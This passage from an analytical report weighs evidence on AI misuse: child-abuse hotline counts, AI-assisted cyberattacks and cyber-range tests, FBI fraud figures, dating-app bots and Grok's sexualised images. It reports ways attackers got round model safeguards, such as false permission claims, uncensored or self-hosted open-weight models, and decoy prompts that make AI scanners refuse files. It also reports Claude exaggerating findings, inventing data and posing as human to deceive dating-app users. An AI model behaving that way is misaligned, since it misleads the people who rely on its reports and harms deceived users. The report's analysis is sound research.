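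Beaumont, who investigates such attacks for a living, pointed out that the firms called in after a break-in mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his conclusion that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". That goes too far in the other direction, because knowing how a gang got in doesn't show whether AI helped it write the malware or choose the victim. Miessler's database also includes an AI-assisted ransomware business from January 2025 that it grades as confirmed. The withdrawn paper's estimate was bad, but its withdrawal doesn't provide a better one.

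### A million reports from one company

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a child-protection hotline run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Anyone who saw only those numbers would conclude that offenders had begun producing AI-generated abuse images on a vast scale.

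But Amazon filed 1.1 million of the reports for 2025. A Bloomberg investigation revealed in January 2026 that Amazon had scanned data gathered to train its AI models, using software that compared the files with a database of known abuse images of real victims. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The spokesperson added that the company had deliberately set the software to flag too much, which produced many false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which republished the investigation. Many of the reports may therefore have involved no abuse material. Amazon couldn't say where the files came from, so investigators could do nothing with the reports.

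Amazon's reports were easy to misread because the hotline's form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a newly generated image, a text request for one, or an old photograph in training data. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the hotline had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, calculates that at least 78 per cent of those reports involved no AI-generated material. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the mistake. The newspaper published a correction the next day, saying the reports covered AI-generated material and attempts to create it. That was still wrong about most of them, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out.

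Nobody in this episode had an obvious motive to inflate the figure. It made Amazon look worse, because people assumed that the company's own products had made the images. NCMEC had little reason to embarrass Amazon, which helps to fund it and has a seat on its board. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was modernising its systems to collect clearer reports, but that the quality of reports would always be limited by the details companies chose to give. An organisation that depends on donations and public money might be slow to correct a number that makes its work look more urgent, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

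Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material and that reports of it were "very low-volume". Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) broke down the rest of the 2025 reports, with less reassuring results.

| AI-related reports in 2025, other than Amazon's | Number (at least) |
|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
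| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users who applied AI tools to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000 |

Only about 7,000 reports clearly involved finished AI-generated material, so Pfefferkorn is right by that measure. But NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders who had, made or tried to make such material. Most of the surge was an error, but even without Amazon's reports, the categories add up to about 330,000 AI-related reports, almost five times the total for all of 2024.

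Reports to the same hotline can also produce an undercount. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the reports had flagged just over 11,000. Relying on the checkbox in 2025, by contrast, would have added a million reports that had nothing to do with AI-generated files.

A change in the law can have a similar effect on a count. Online platforms made 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made such reports mandatory. Trafficking itself did not increase twelvefold in those two years, and NCMEC thinks the higher figure is closer to reality.

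### Misuse that nobody counts

Very few hotline reports come from victims, so the figures don't directly show what victims have suffered. Of the 21.3 million reports that the CyberTipline received in 2025, about 170,000 came from the public and about 5,700 directly from a victim. Companies sent the rest, and five companies accounted for more than three-quarters of their reports.

Many cases of AI-assisted fraud and hacking are never counted. Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 computer break-ins. If victims discover 600 of them, investigators recognise AI in 30 per cent of those, and someone publishes 20 per cent of the recognised cases, a database could list at most 36. If investigators then learned to recognise AI in 60 per cent of the discovered cases, the database could list 72, even though criminals' use of AI had not changed.

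Victims find it especially hard to recognise AI use. Someone who loses money to a well-written email cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and the bank has little reason to find out. The clues become fewer as models write better. Some victims are too ashamed to report a crime, and a company may not report a breach because it doesn't want its customers to hear of it.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to judge whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful relative to people's exposure to them. They had to label both "unclassifiable" because they needed the number of attempts, and attackers don't report their failures.

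Developers know more than they publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold a developer to account when the records stay inside the company. New laws only partly fix this. The European Union requires providers of some AI systems to report serious incidents, but does not require officials to publish the reports. California's SB 53 applies to a few leading developers, covers only very severe events, and does not require public disclosure, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

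*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that they also favour sudden, alarming events over harm that builds up slowly, such as subtle persuasion. Coverage may fall just as a crime becomes common, because the hundredth scam with a cloned voice is less newsworthy than the first. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that public attention raises the count and routine lowers it, and suggests that underreporting is much the larger effect.

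The largest gap in the counts may be misuse of open-weight models, because their developers can't see it and so can't write threat reports about it. Of the 289 attacks in Miessler's database, 170 have no named model. Some of those attackers may have used open-weight models, and others may have used Claude or ChatGPT without anyone discovering it.

This gap makes it risky to compare companies or types of model by their number of known cases. Anthropic appears often in records of misuse partly because it looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. A developer that stopped looking, or that released its models for anyone to download, would probably appear less often.

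## Evidence on cyberattacks

Incident database entries rarely show what the AI did in an attack. Detailed investigations sometimes do, because investigators have read the attacker's prompts or recovered their files. The most disputed is Anthropic's account of the Chinese espionage campaign, which Yann LeCun dismissed as an attempt at regulatory capture.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the spies targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

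The spies built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the spies claimed to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The spies chose the targets themselves and approved the most important steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it.

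Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests. In one of the report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the working time was therefore between about 1 and 14 per cent.

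Share of working time is a poor measure of uplift, because people can make the decisions that matter in a small part of the time an operation takes. The spies relied overwhelmingly on free, publicly available security tools, which Claude operated for them. A skilled team could have used the same tools without Claude, though it would have needed more people or more time, and Anthropic did not measure how much more.

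Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A company that only wanted to advertise a fearsome product would probably have left out the errors and the low success rate.

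Security researchers complained, with some justification, that Anthropic's 13-page report lacked technical evidence. Threat reports often list "indicators of compromise", traces such as server addresses and file signatures that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic's report includes none. It also doesn't name the victims, which is easier to defend because they may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The attackers used common tools, which may have left few distinctive traces, but a list of their servers would have let outsiders check part of Anthropic's account.

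Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group behind the campaign broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They work for Anthropic, so this isn't independent confirmation of Anthropic's 2025 account. Other companies have also reported similar attacks, based on their own evidence, which makes that account more plausible but doesn't confirm its details.

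### Google's reports of 2026

Google competes with Anthropic, and its threat analysts have different sources of information. They can see how people misuse Google's model, Gemini, and they work with Mandiant, a Google unit that investigates break-ins for clients.

In May 2026, Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google believed that AI had helped to develop the exploit. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it bypassed the second step of a two-step login on a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google alerted the maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

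Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score for the flaw. Chatbots often add such things and few criminals would bother to, so they are good evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The evidence that AI also found the flaw is weaker. Google's analysts point out that the flaw came from a programmer's mistaken assumption, which is a kind of error that fuzzers tend to miss and language models are good at noticing, but human experts notice such errors too.

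Google also found in its May report that hackers most commonly use language models the way other people do, for research and for fixing technical problems.

In September, Google reported a faster attack, in which a criminal group broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of login credentials from third parties in less than six hours. The group used an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the operation, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that the AI system fixed its own technical problems without an operator.

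Even so, Google said then that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets. A group with suspected links to China had tried to design such a system with Gemini but had not managed to build it.

Ten weeks later, Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what it believed was the first attack run by AI from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watched for security updates to widely used software. For each update, the system worked out which flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and used it on targets that had not installed the update. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. This was misuse because people had built the system and given it access to AI models, but Google found no human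 involvement at any stage of the intrusion.

Google did not name a group or a government. It identified the hackers as Russian-speaking from comments in their code, which is weak evidence because a hacker can write comments in another language to mislead investigators. Uncertainty about who the hackers were doesn't affect the more important finding about automation.

The attack was fast but left plenty of traces for investigators. Otto also reports that after the makers of PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably written by AI. Counting these files as attacks would greatly overstate the danger, though an attacker needs only one working exploit.

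Google counted an average of eight zero-days exploited by attackers per month in 2025 and 11 per month earlier in 2026, then 22 in August. These counts are closer to a measure of harm than a collection of striking cases is, and they weaken the reassurance in September that nobody had yet seen attacks rise with AI's new abilities.

A month with 22 or more such flaws would occur by chance only about once in 440 months if they turned up independently at a steady rate of 11 a month. But they don't turn up independently, because one gang may exploit several flaws in a single campaign. Google may also have become better at detecting them. The count includes all exploited zero-days, whether or not AI helped to find them, and it doesn't show how many organisations attackers broke into or how much victims lost. The count is a warning sign, but several more months of data are needed to judge it.

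Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said these attackers are exploiting problems that organisations haven't fixed, much faster and on a larger scale, but with no "groundbreaking methods" (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*). His account supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for downstream defences, provided organisations can install updates in time.

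### Attackers who exposed their own records

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment company Cisco, collected records of what hackers had asked programming tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The tools keep these records, and some hackers had accidentally exposed theirs online.

These logs have an advantage over AI developers' threat reports because the developers don't choose which cases outsiders see. But the logs are biased toward people careless enough to expose their files, who may be less skilled than the average attacker. Axios reports that the hackers used mostly closed models, but many of the logs came from tools built around such models, so the logs can't show how many other criminals prefer open-weight ones.

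In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) sorts the activity into three groups. Some people used AI to write malicious software, some to expand criminal operations, and many to search for security flaws, which can be legal.

Safeguards did little to stop these people. The logs showed Talos that users usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos found no elaborate tricks. When one user's model refused, the user switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. In another case, a model objected to helping with an attack meant to overload a website, but the tools for it already existed.

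Acronis, which sells backup and security software, reached a more encouraging conclusion about safeguards from a case it published in November 2026. A single operator in Taiwan built a network of 12 AI agents and targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities and emergency services. Acronis' account of the case, *BOSSAI*, reports confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

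Commercial models helped this operator build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for or exploit flaws in the targets. They requested proof that the work was legal and stopped when the operator provided none. Chinese open-weight models also refused, some with lectures on cybercrime law. The operator finally ran models modified not to refuse, but these were less capable, and the operator lacked the computing power to run them well.

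The agents made many mistakes and produced more information than one person could handle. The operator had told them to work without asking for help. They passed over a military base in Honduras because they classified it as outside their assignment.

Talos and Acronis could both be right about whether safeguards work, although they seem to disagree. Talos looked at many users, most of whom persuaded a model to help, while Acronis studied one operator who didn't offer the proof that the models requested. Acronis says it doesn't know what would have happened if the operator had forged a letter of permission. The 2025 spies had some success with a similar lie. Safeguards based on what users say about themselves will mostly stop people who lie badly. But the Acronis case shows that refusals can hinder even someone who gets around them by switching models, because the substitute may be worse.

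The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) covers another way around an AI company's safeguards, which Google described in its September report. A group with suspected links to China appears to have run an open-weight model on the computers of organisations it had broken into, so that no AI provider could monitor its requests.

### What the security firms' agreement is worth

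Google, Cisco and Acronis all sell protection against the attacks they describe. On the day of its November report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promoted a Gemini-based security product. Republican senators had suspected AI companies of generating demand for security products, and Google, for example, can profit from both the AI and the defence against it.

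Three firms with the same motive can exaggerate in the same way. The invented company in the earlier example warned of a danger 90 per cent of the time when it was real and 60 per cent of the time when it wasn't. An outsider who thought the danger 30 per cent likely should raise that to about 59 per cent if three such firms all gave the warning, each from its own evidence, but only to 39 per cent if all three repeated one firm's finding.

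The real firms mostly had their own evidence. Google drew on break-ins and misuse of Gemini, Talos on exposed logs, and Acronis on an attacker's infrastructure. Their reports also include findings that do little to help sales, such as the broken exploits and the agents that ignored a military base. It is very unlikely that they all invented the same kind of crime and added such details.

The firms' agreement is therefore strong evidence that criminals and spies use AI agents to break into networks. It is much weaker evidence for broad statements about how common or harmful this is. Hultquist said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He may be right, but this is an assumption and doesn't measure how many attackers use AI. The phrase "in some capacity" also covers everything from translating an email to the attack on French websites.

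### 832 banned accounts

For Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues selected accounts whose users left enough detail about their activities to classify them. They recorded 13,873 uses of hacking techniques listed in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. 67 per cent used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5 per cent used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one computer to others after a break-in. These uses are less dramatic than the cases in the threat reports, and probably more typical of misuse.

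The study's main finding is that the share of users Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The ratings come from a score out of 100 that combines the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them. With multiplication, a user who had written working malware but had no known victim would score zero on harm and therefore zero overall. Adding lets Anthropic notice such a user early, which is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate. But it also means that a high score doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and the researchers say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

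The share of dangerous users can rise even if their number doesn't. Suppose Anthropic studied 150 accounts in one period and rated 50 of them (33 per cent) as medium risk or higher. If 60 of the low-risk users then moved to another company's model and nothing else changed, the same 50 would make up 56 per cent of the remaining 90. Better detection of serious misuse could also raise the share, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed.

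Behaviour also seems to have changed. In the second half of the year, users asked more often for help with finding accounts inside a network and extracting data automatically, and less often with phishing and developing attack tools. This fits the move from advice to action that Google and Acronis describe. But the data come from the same selected accounts, so they are better evidence that some people changed how they misuse Claude than that misuse increased overall.

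### Does AI replace skill?

Guru and colleagues also found that a user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28. This is usually taken to mean that skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic made a stronger claim in its September 2026 threat report, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

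Biasini reports almost the opposite. In the Talos logs, what attackers achieved with AI depended heavily on their existing skill. Beginners made working malware that did little and that they couldn't improve, while experts built far more complex tools.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each company measured. Anthropic scored how worrying someone's use of Claude was, while Talos looked at results. A beginner who asks an agent to break into a hospital may score high with Anthropic even if the attempt would fail, so the weak correlation doesn't show that beginners are now as successful as experts.

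In some of Anthropic's cases, individuals or small groups did work that would once have required a team. CyberScoop reports that one case in the September report involved Chinese undergraduates who ran an operation to produce exploits. But students can be highly skilled, so their age or lack of a degree doesn't show that AI supplied the skill.

### Speed, scale and depth

In its September report, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped attackers by looking at how fast they worked, how many targets they could handle, and how deeply they could get into each one. The report's cases include examples of all three.

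| Kind of uplift | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Criminals went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours | The same criminals' speed before they used AI |
| Scale | One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code | The same search with an ordinary program |
| Depth | A criminal used Claude to understand a software company's systems and took data from thousands of its customers | A skilled intruder without AI |

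The criminals in the table were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts. In one breach of a technology provider, they took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic's account shows that serious AI-assisted hacking happens outside the laboratory. But Anthropic acknowledges that criminals searched the internet for weak systems, stole data and sold it before they had AI. It believes AI has made this kind of crime larger in scale and more severe. The cases are consistent with that belief, but they don't measure how much difference AI made.

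Scale is the hardest of the three to judge from a large number alone. Criminals have long used ordinary programs to search millions of files, and the criminal in the table used an existing tool to look for the passwords. AI may have helped the criminal build a system around that tool or decide what to do with the results. An investigator would have to separate AI's contribution from the tool's before crediting AI with all 1.8 million apps.

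The Russian espionage case is better evidence that AI makes attackers faster. The group that used agents to rewrite its malware also used AI to set up phishing, maintain access to accounts, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in drones. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

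Spies normally have to spend time replacing a tool once security software recognises it. If AI can replace tools automatically, defenders can no longer impose that delay. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It did not publish how long the group had taken to replace its tools before it used AI.

Outsiders can check more of this report than of the 2025 report. It names the malware and lists indicators of compromise for the Russian group, and Microsoft had already described part of the operation. Anthropic therefore seems to have addressed at least part of the complaint about missing technical evidence, whether or not it did so because of the critics.

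### Tests on a simulated network

Case reports describe what some attackers have done. Researchers can also run capability tests, which measure what a model can do against a target and under conditions they choose. They give every model the same task, so comparisons between models don't depend on how many cases each company publishes.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). Nobody had deliberately planted a way into the network, and both models did original security research to get through it. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face breach, had never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

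The test had three conditions that made the task easier than a real attack might be:

- No defenders were watching the network. A real company's staff might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off, especially if the models were as noisy as the system that attacked French websites.
- The institute had switched the models' safeguards off. An ordinary customer would have had to get around them, though the Talos logs suggest that this is sometimes easy.
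- A mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A real attacker would have had to get that access some other way, perhaps with stolen passwords.

These conditions matter for estimating a criminal's chance of success, but the result is still important. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks at night. At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could also afford about 59 attempts, so even a much lower success rate could be worth paying for. If one attempt in 20 succeeded, the attacker could expect about three successes.

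The improvement between models is easier to interpret than the success rate. The institute says that in April 2026 the model Claude Mythos Preview beat its small, weakly defended test network for the first time. Eight months later, two models could beat the hardest test network. The setup error makes that comparison less reliable, but it probably can't explain the whole difference.

Tests like this also help explain why past cases may be a poor guide to future ones. Except in a distillation case, the people in Anthropic's September report did not use the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so their crimes show what attackers could do with weaker AI. If open-weight models are still four to eight months behind the best closed ones, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027.

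Attackers would still need the computers to run such a model, and the Taiwanese operator had trouble with exactly this.

Security firms run their own tests. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, built a system of cooperating agents called Zealot to attack a cloud environment. Unit 42 explained that most public discussion of autonomous attacks on such systems was speculative and that there was little evidence of real ones. Google's September and November reports have since provided some evidence, at least for attacks on cloud systems and websites in general. Tests are still useful because other researchers can repeat them, whereas nobody can rerun the attack on the French websites with a human team to compare their performance.

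### Losses, comparisons and defenders

The harm in these cases is reported as stolen records and passwords and lost hours, and only rarely as money. Even a complete list of losses from attacks that used AI would not show how much AI had added to them.

Researchers could measure the difference AI makes by comparing gangs that use it with gangs that don't. Suppose each group made 100 successful break-ins in one year, and in the next year the AI users made 180 and the others 130. The others' increase suggests that 30 of the AI users' 80 extra break-ins had some other cause, such as more companies going online, which would leave about 50 due to AI. But if ambitious gangs adopted AI first, their break-ins might have increased faster than the others' even without it, and the true figure would be lower.

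If every hacking group already uses AI, as Hultquist's remark suggests, researchers have no group without it for comparison. They would have to compare the same groups before and after they adopted AI, or run experiments in which professional testers attack practice networks with and without it.

Any estimate of AI's overall effect must also subtract the attacks that AI prevents. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find flaws in software and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the data from its investigation of the 2025 campaign. These benefits are even harder to count than successful attacks, and the companies that announce them usually have a product to sell.

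Better defence can also help attackers for a while, because they can find a flaw by studying the security update that fixes it. The system in Google's November report worked this way. Suppose a company takes 30 days to install updates and attackers need 20 days to turn an update into an exploit. The company is then exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. A company that installs updates within a week would have been safe before, but is now exposed for up to six days.

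| Time to install an update | Days exposed if an exploit takes 20 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | 29 |
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |

If AI helps software makers find and fix twice as many flaws, companies that are slow to install updates will have twice as many waiting, and attackers will have twice as many clues to flaws they can exploit. Companies that install updates automatically could become safer, because the updates would remove flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. AI could therefore improve security for a large technology firm and worsen it for a hospital with old computers, and an average across both would hide the difference.

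Attackers have also started to exploit AI safeguards. Riley reports that Google found malicious programs containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The requests were probably meant to make an AI security scanner refuse to read the file and miss the malicious code.

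## Evidence on fraud, sexual images and political manipulation

Most of the evidence on AI hacking comes from companies that sell protection against it. Much of the evidence on fraud and sexual images comes from victims, police and charities, who have no stake in the competition between AI companies. But a record of a criminal using AI doesn't show that AI caused the loss.

### What the FBI's AI label covers

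The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2 per cent of the roughly one million complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2025, and 4.3 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

A complaint gets the label only if the person filing it mentions AI, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers. Someone who lost money to a scam message without suspecting that a chatbot wrote it is therefore missing from the figure. Many victims don't know they are being scammed at all. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as targets of cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 per cent of them had not realised they were being cheated.

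For this reason, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure may well be a minimum for losses in which AI played some part, but not for losses that wouldn't have happened without AI. Someone who buys shares in a fake AI company will probably mention AI in the complaint, even though the scam doesn't require it. And when a scammer did use a chatbot, the total includes the victim's whole loss, even money that a human writer could have extracted just as well.

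| Type of fraud | AI-labelled losses | All losses | AI-labelled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | almost $13 million | $363 million | about 3.5% |

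The average AI-labelled complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average of $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the gap arises because investment fraud, which causes very large losses with or without AI, makes up a fifth of the AI-labelled complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. Among investment frauds, the average loss is 22 per cent higher in AI-labelled complaints than in complaints generally, and among all other crimes it is 11 per cent higher. Even those differences might arise because people who have lost more write longer complaints and so are more likely to mention AI.

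The FBI did not use the label in 2024, so nobody can yet say whether these losses are rising. People aged 60 and over suffered 39 per cent of the AI-labelled losses and 37 per cent of all losses, so the figures do not suggest that AI-assisted fraud especially hurts older people.

### The Arup video call

The best-known case of AI-assisted fraud is better evidence than the totals because we know what the victim was thinking. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message purportedly from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. Hong Kong police said they were all fakes. The employee sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

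The video call succeeded after the written message had failed. A con artist without AI would have struggled to stage that call, so most of the loss can fairly be attributed to the technology. The defence would still have been an old-fashioned rule that somebody phones the finance chief on a known number before paying.

One fraud of this size would equal about 85 per cent of all the losses the FBI recorded as AI-related business email compromise in 2025. When single cases are that large, the annual total depends heavily on whether a few companies report them and mention AI, and one more case could nearly double it the next year.

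### A $40 billion forecast

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte forecast that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, a rise of about 32 per cent a year. The forecast describes fraud in general, though people often quote the $40 billion as the coming cost of AI fraud. Its 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded that year for internet crime of every kind. Growth at the forecast rate would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, close to the $20.9 billion that the FBI recorded.

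Less than a twentieth of that money was labelled as involving AI. Much of the rest could involve AI use that went unnoticed, but the growth in losses before ChatGPT is a reason to doubt it. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an average of 57 per cent a year, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Between 2022 and 2025 they rose by an average of 27 per cent a year. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom probably swelled the earlier increase, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI adds nothing. But fraud can grow very fast without chatbots, so a rising total is poor evidence of how much they contribute.

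Organised fraudsters also had cheap labour before they had AI. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. A group that already has hundreds of people writing messages under duress gains less from a chatbot than a fraudster working alone does.

### Dating apps with mostly artificial users

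The scam in Anthropic's September report, in which Claude sent 2.36 million messages in two weeks, is an example of such a substitution. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that all their matches were human, though about three profiles in four were artificial. Over those two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio instructed Claude never to admit to being a machine, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to lead each conversation through fixed stages.

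Each message used up part of a customer's allowance, which the customer refilled with coins bought in the app. The software also faked "likes" and visitors and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio paid people by the message or call to handle what Claude couldn't do, such as appearing live on video. These workers chose their replies from three drafted by another AI model.

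A person who typed one message a minute for eight hours every day would write 6,720 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed about 350 such people to match Claude's output. By this rough measure, the uplift in labour was large for a small company. The uplift in money can't be calculated in the same way, because Anthropic gives no figure for what the customers spent, or for what they would have spent on an ordinary dating scam with fewer and slower correspondents.

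### How researchers counted Grok's images

On December 29, 2025, a new feature on X, Elon Musk's social network, let users alter photographs of real people with its chatbot, Grok. SpaceDaily reports that they could type requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes". Because Grok posted the results publicly, outsiders could count them, which is rarely possible with AI misuse.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted. The group judged 12,995 of them (65 per cent) to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's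 AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied that share to all 4.6 million.

With a random sample that large, chance would shift the estimate by only about 31,000 images in either direction. Classification errors could change it much more. If one in ten of the images classified as sexualised were not, and the software had missed none, the total would fall by 300,000. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction, giving a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500.

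In its own deliberately cautious count, The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The campaign group's count of three million also included men and children and covered two more days. Newswav reports that almost two million of the group's images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure.

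Neither count gives the number of victims. One user can make 50 pictures of the same classmate, and some pictures may have shown invented people or users who had asked for pictures of themselves. "Sexualised" also covers more than nudity. But even if nine in ten of the images were harmless for such reasons, 300,000 would remain. Grok was producing sexualised images fast enough to exceed the older Telegram bot's total of some 100,000 every nine hours.

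Sexual forgeries existed before AI, but few people had the skill or patience to make them with photo-editing software. The surge in forgeries started when X removed the need for either, so there is little doubt that the change caused the surge.

### What X and governments did

Newswav reports that X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. But The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) found that people without a subscription could still undress others in photographs after X had said they couldn't.

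Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws, according to The New York Times, and several countries banned Grok. These measures came after millions of images were public. The downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer come too late for a forged picture that goes straight onto a public network. The developer can stop such a picture most easily, because it decides what the tool will draw.

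The episode also counts against the claim that AI companies invent dangers to advertise themselves, because X promoted the feature as entertainment and the warnings came from outside the company.

### Counting AI-made abuse of children

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation assess the material rather than relying on a tick box of the kind that inflated the American hotline's AI figures. In 2025 they identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

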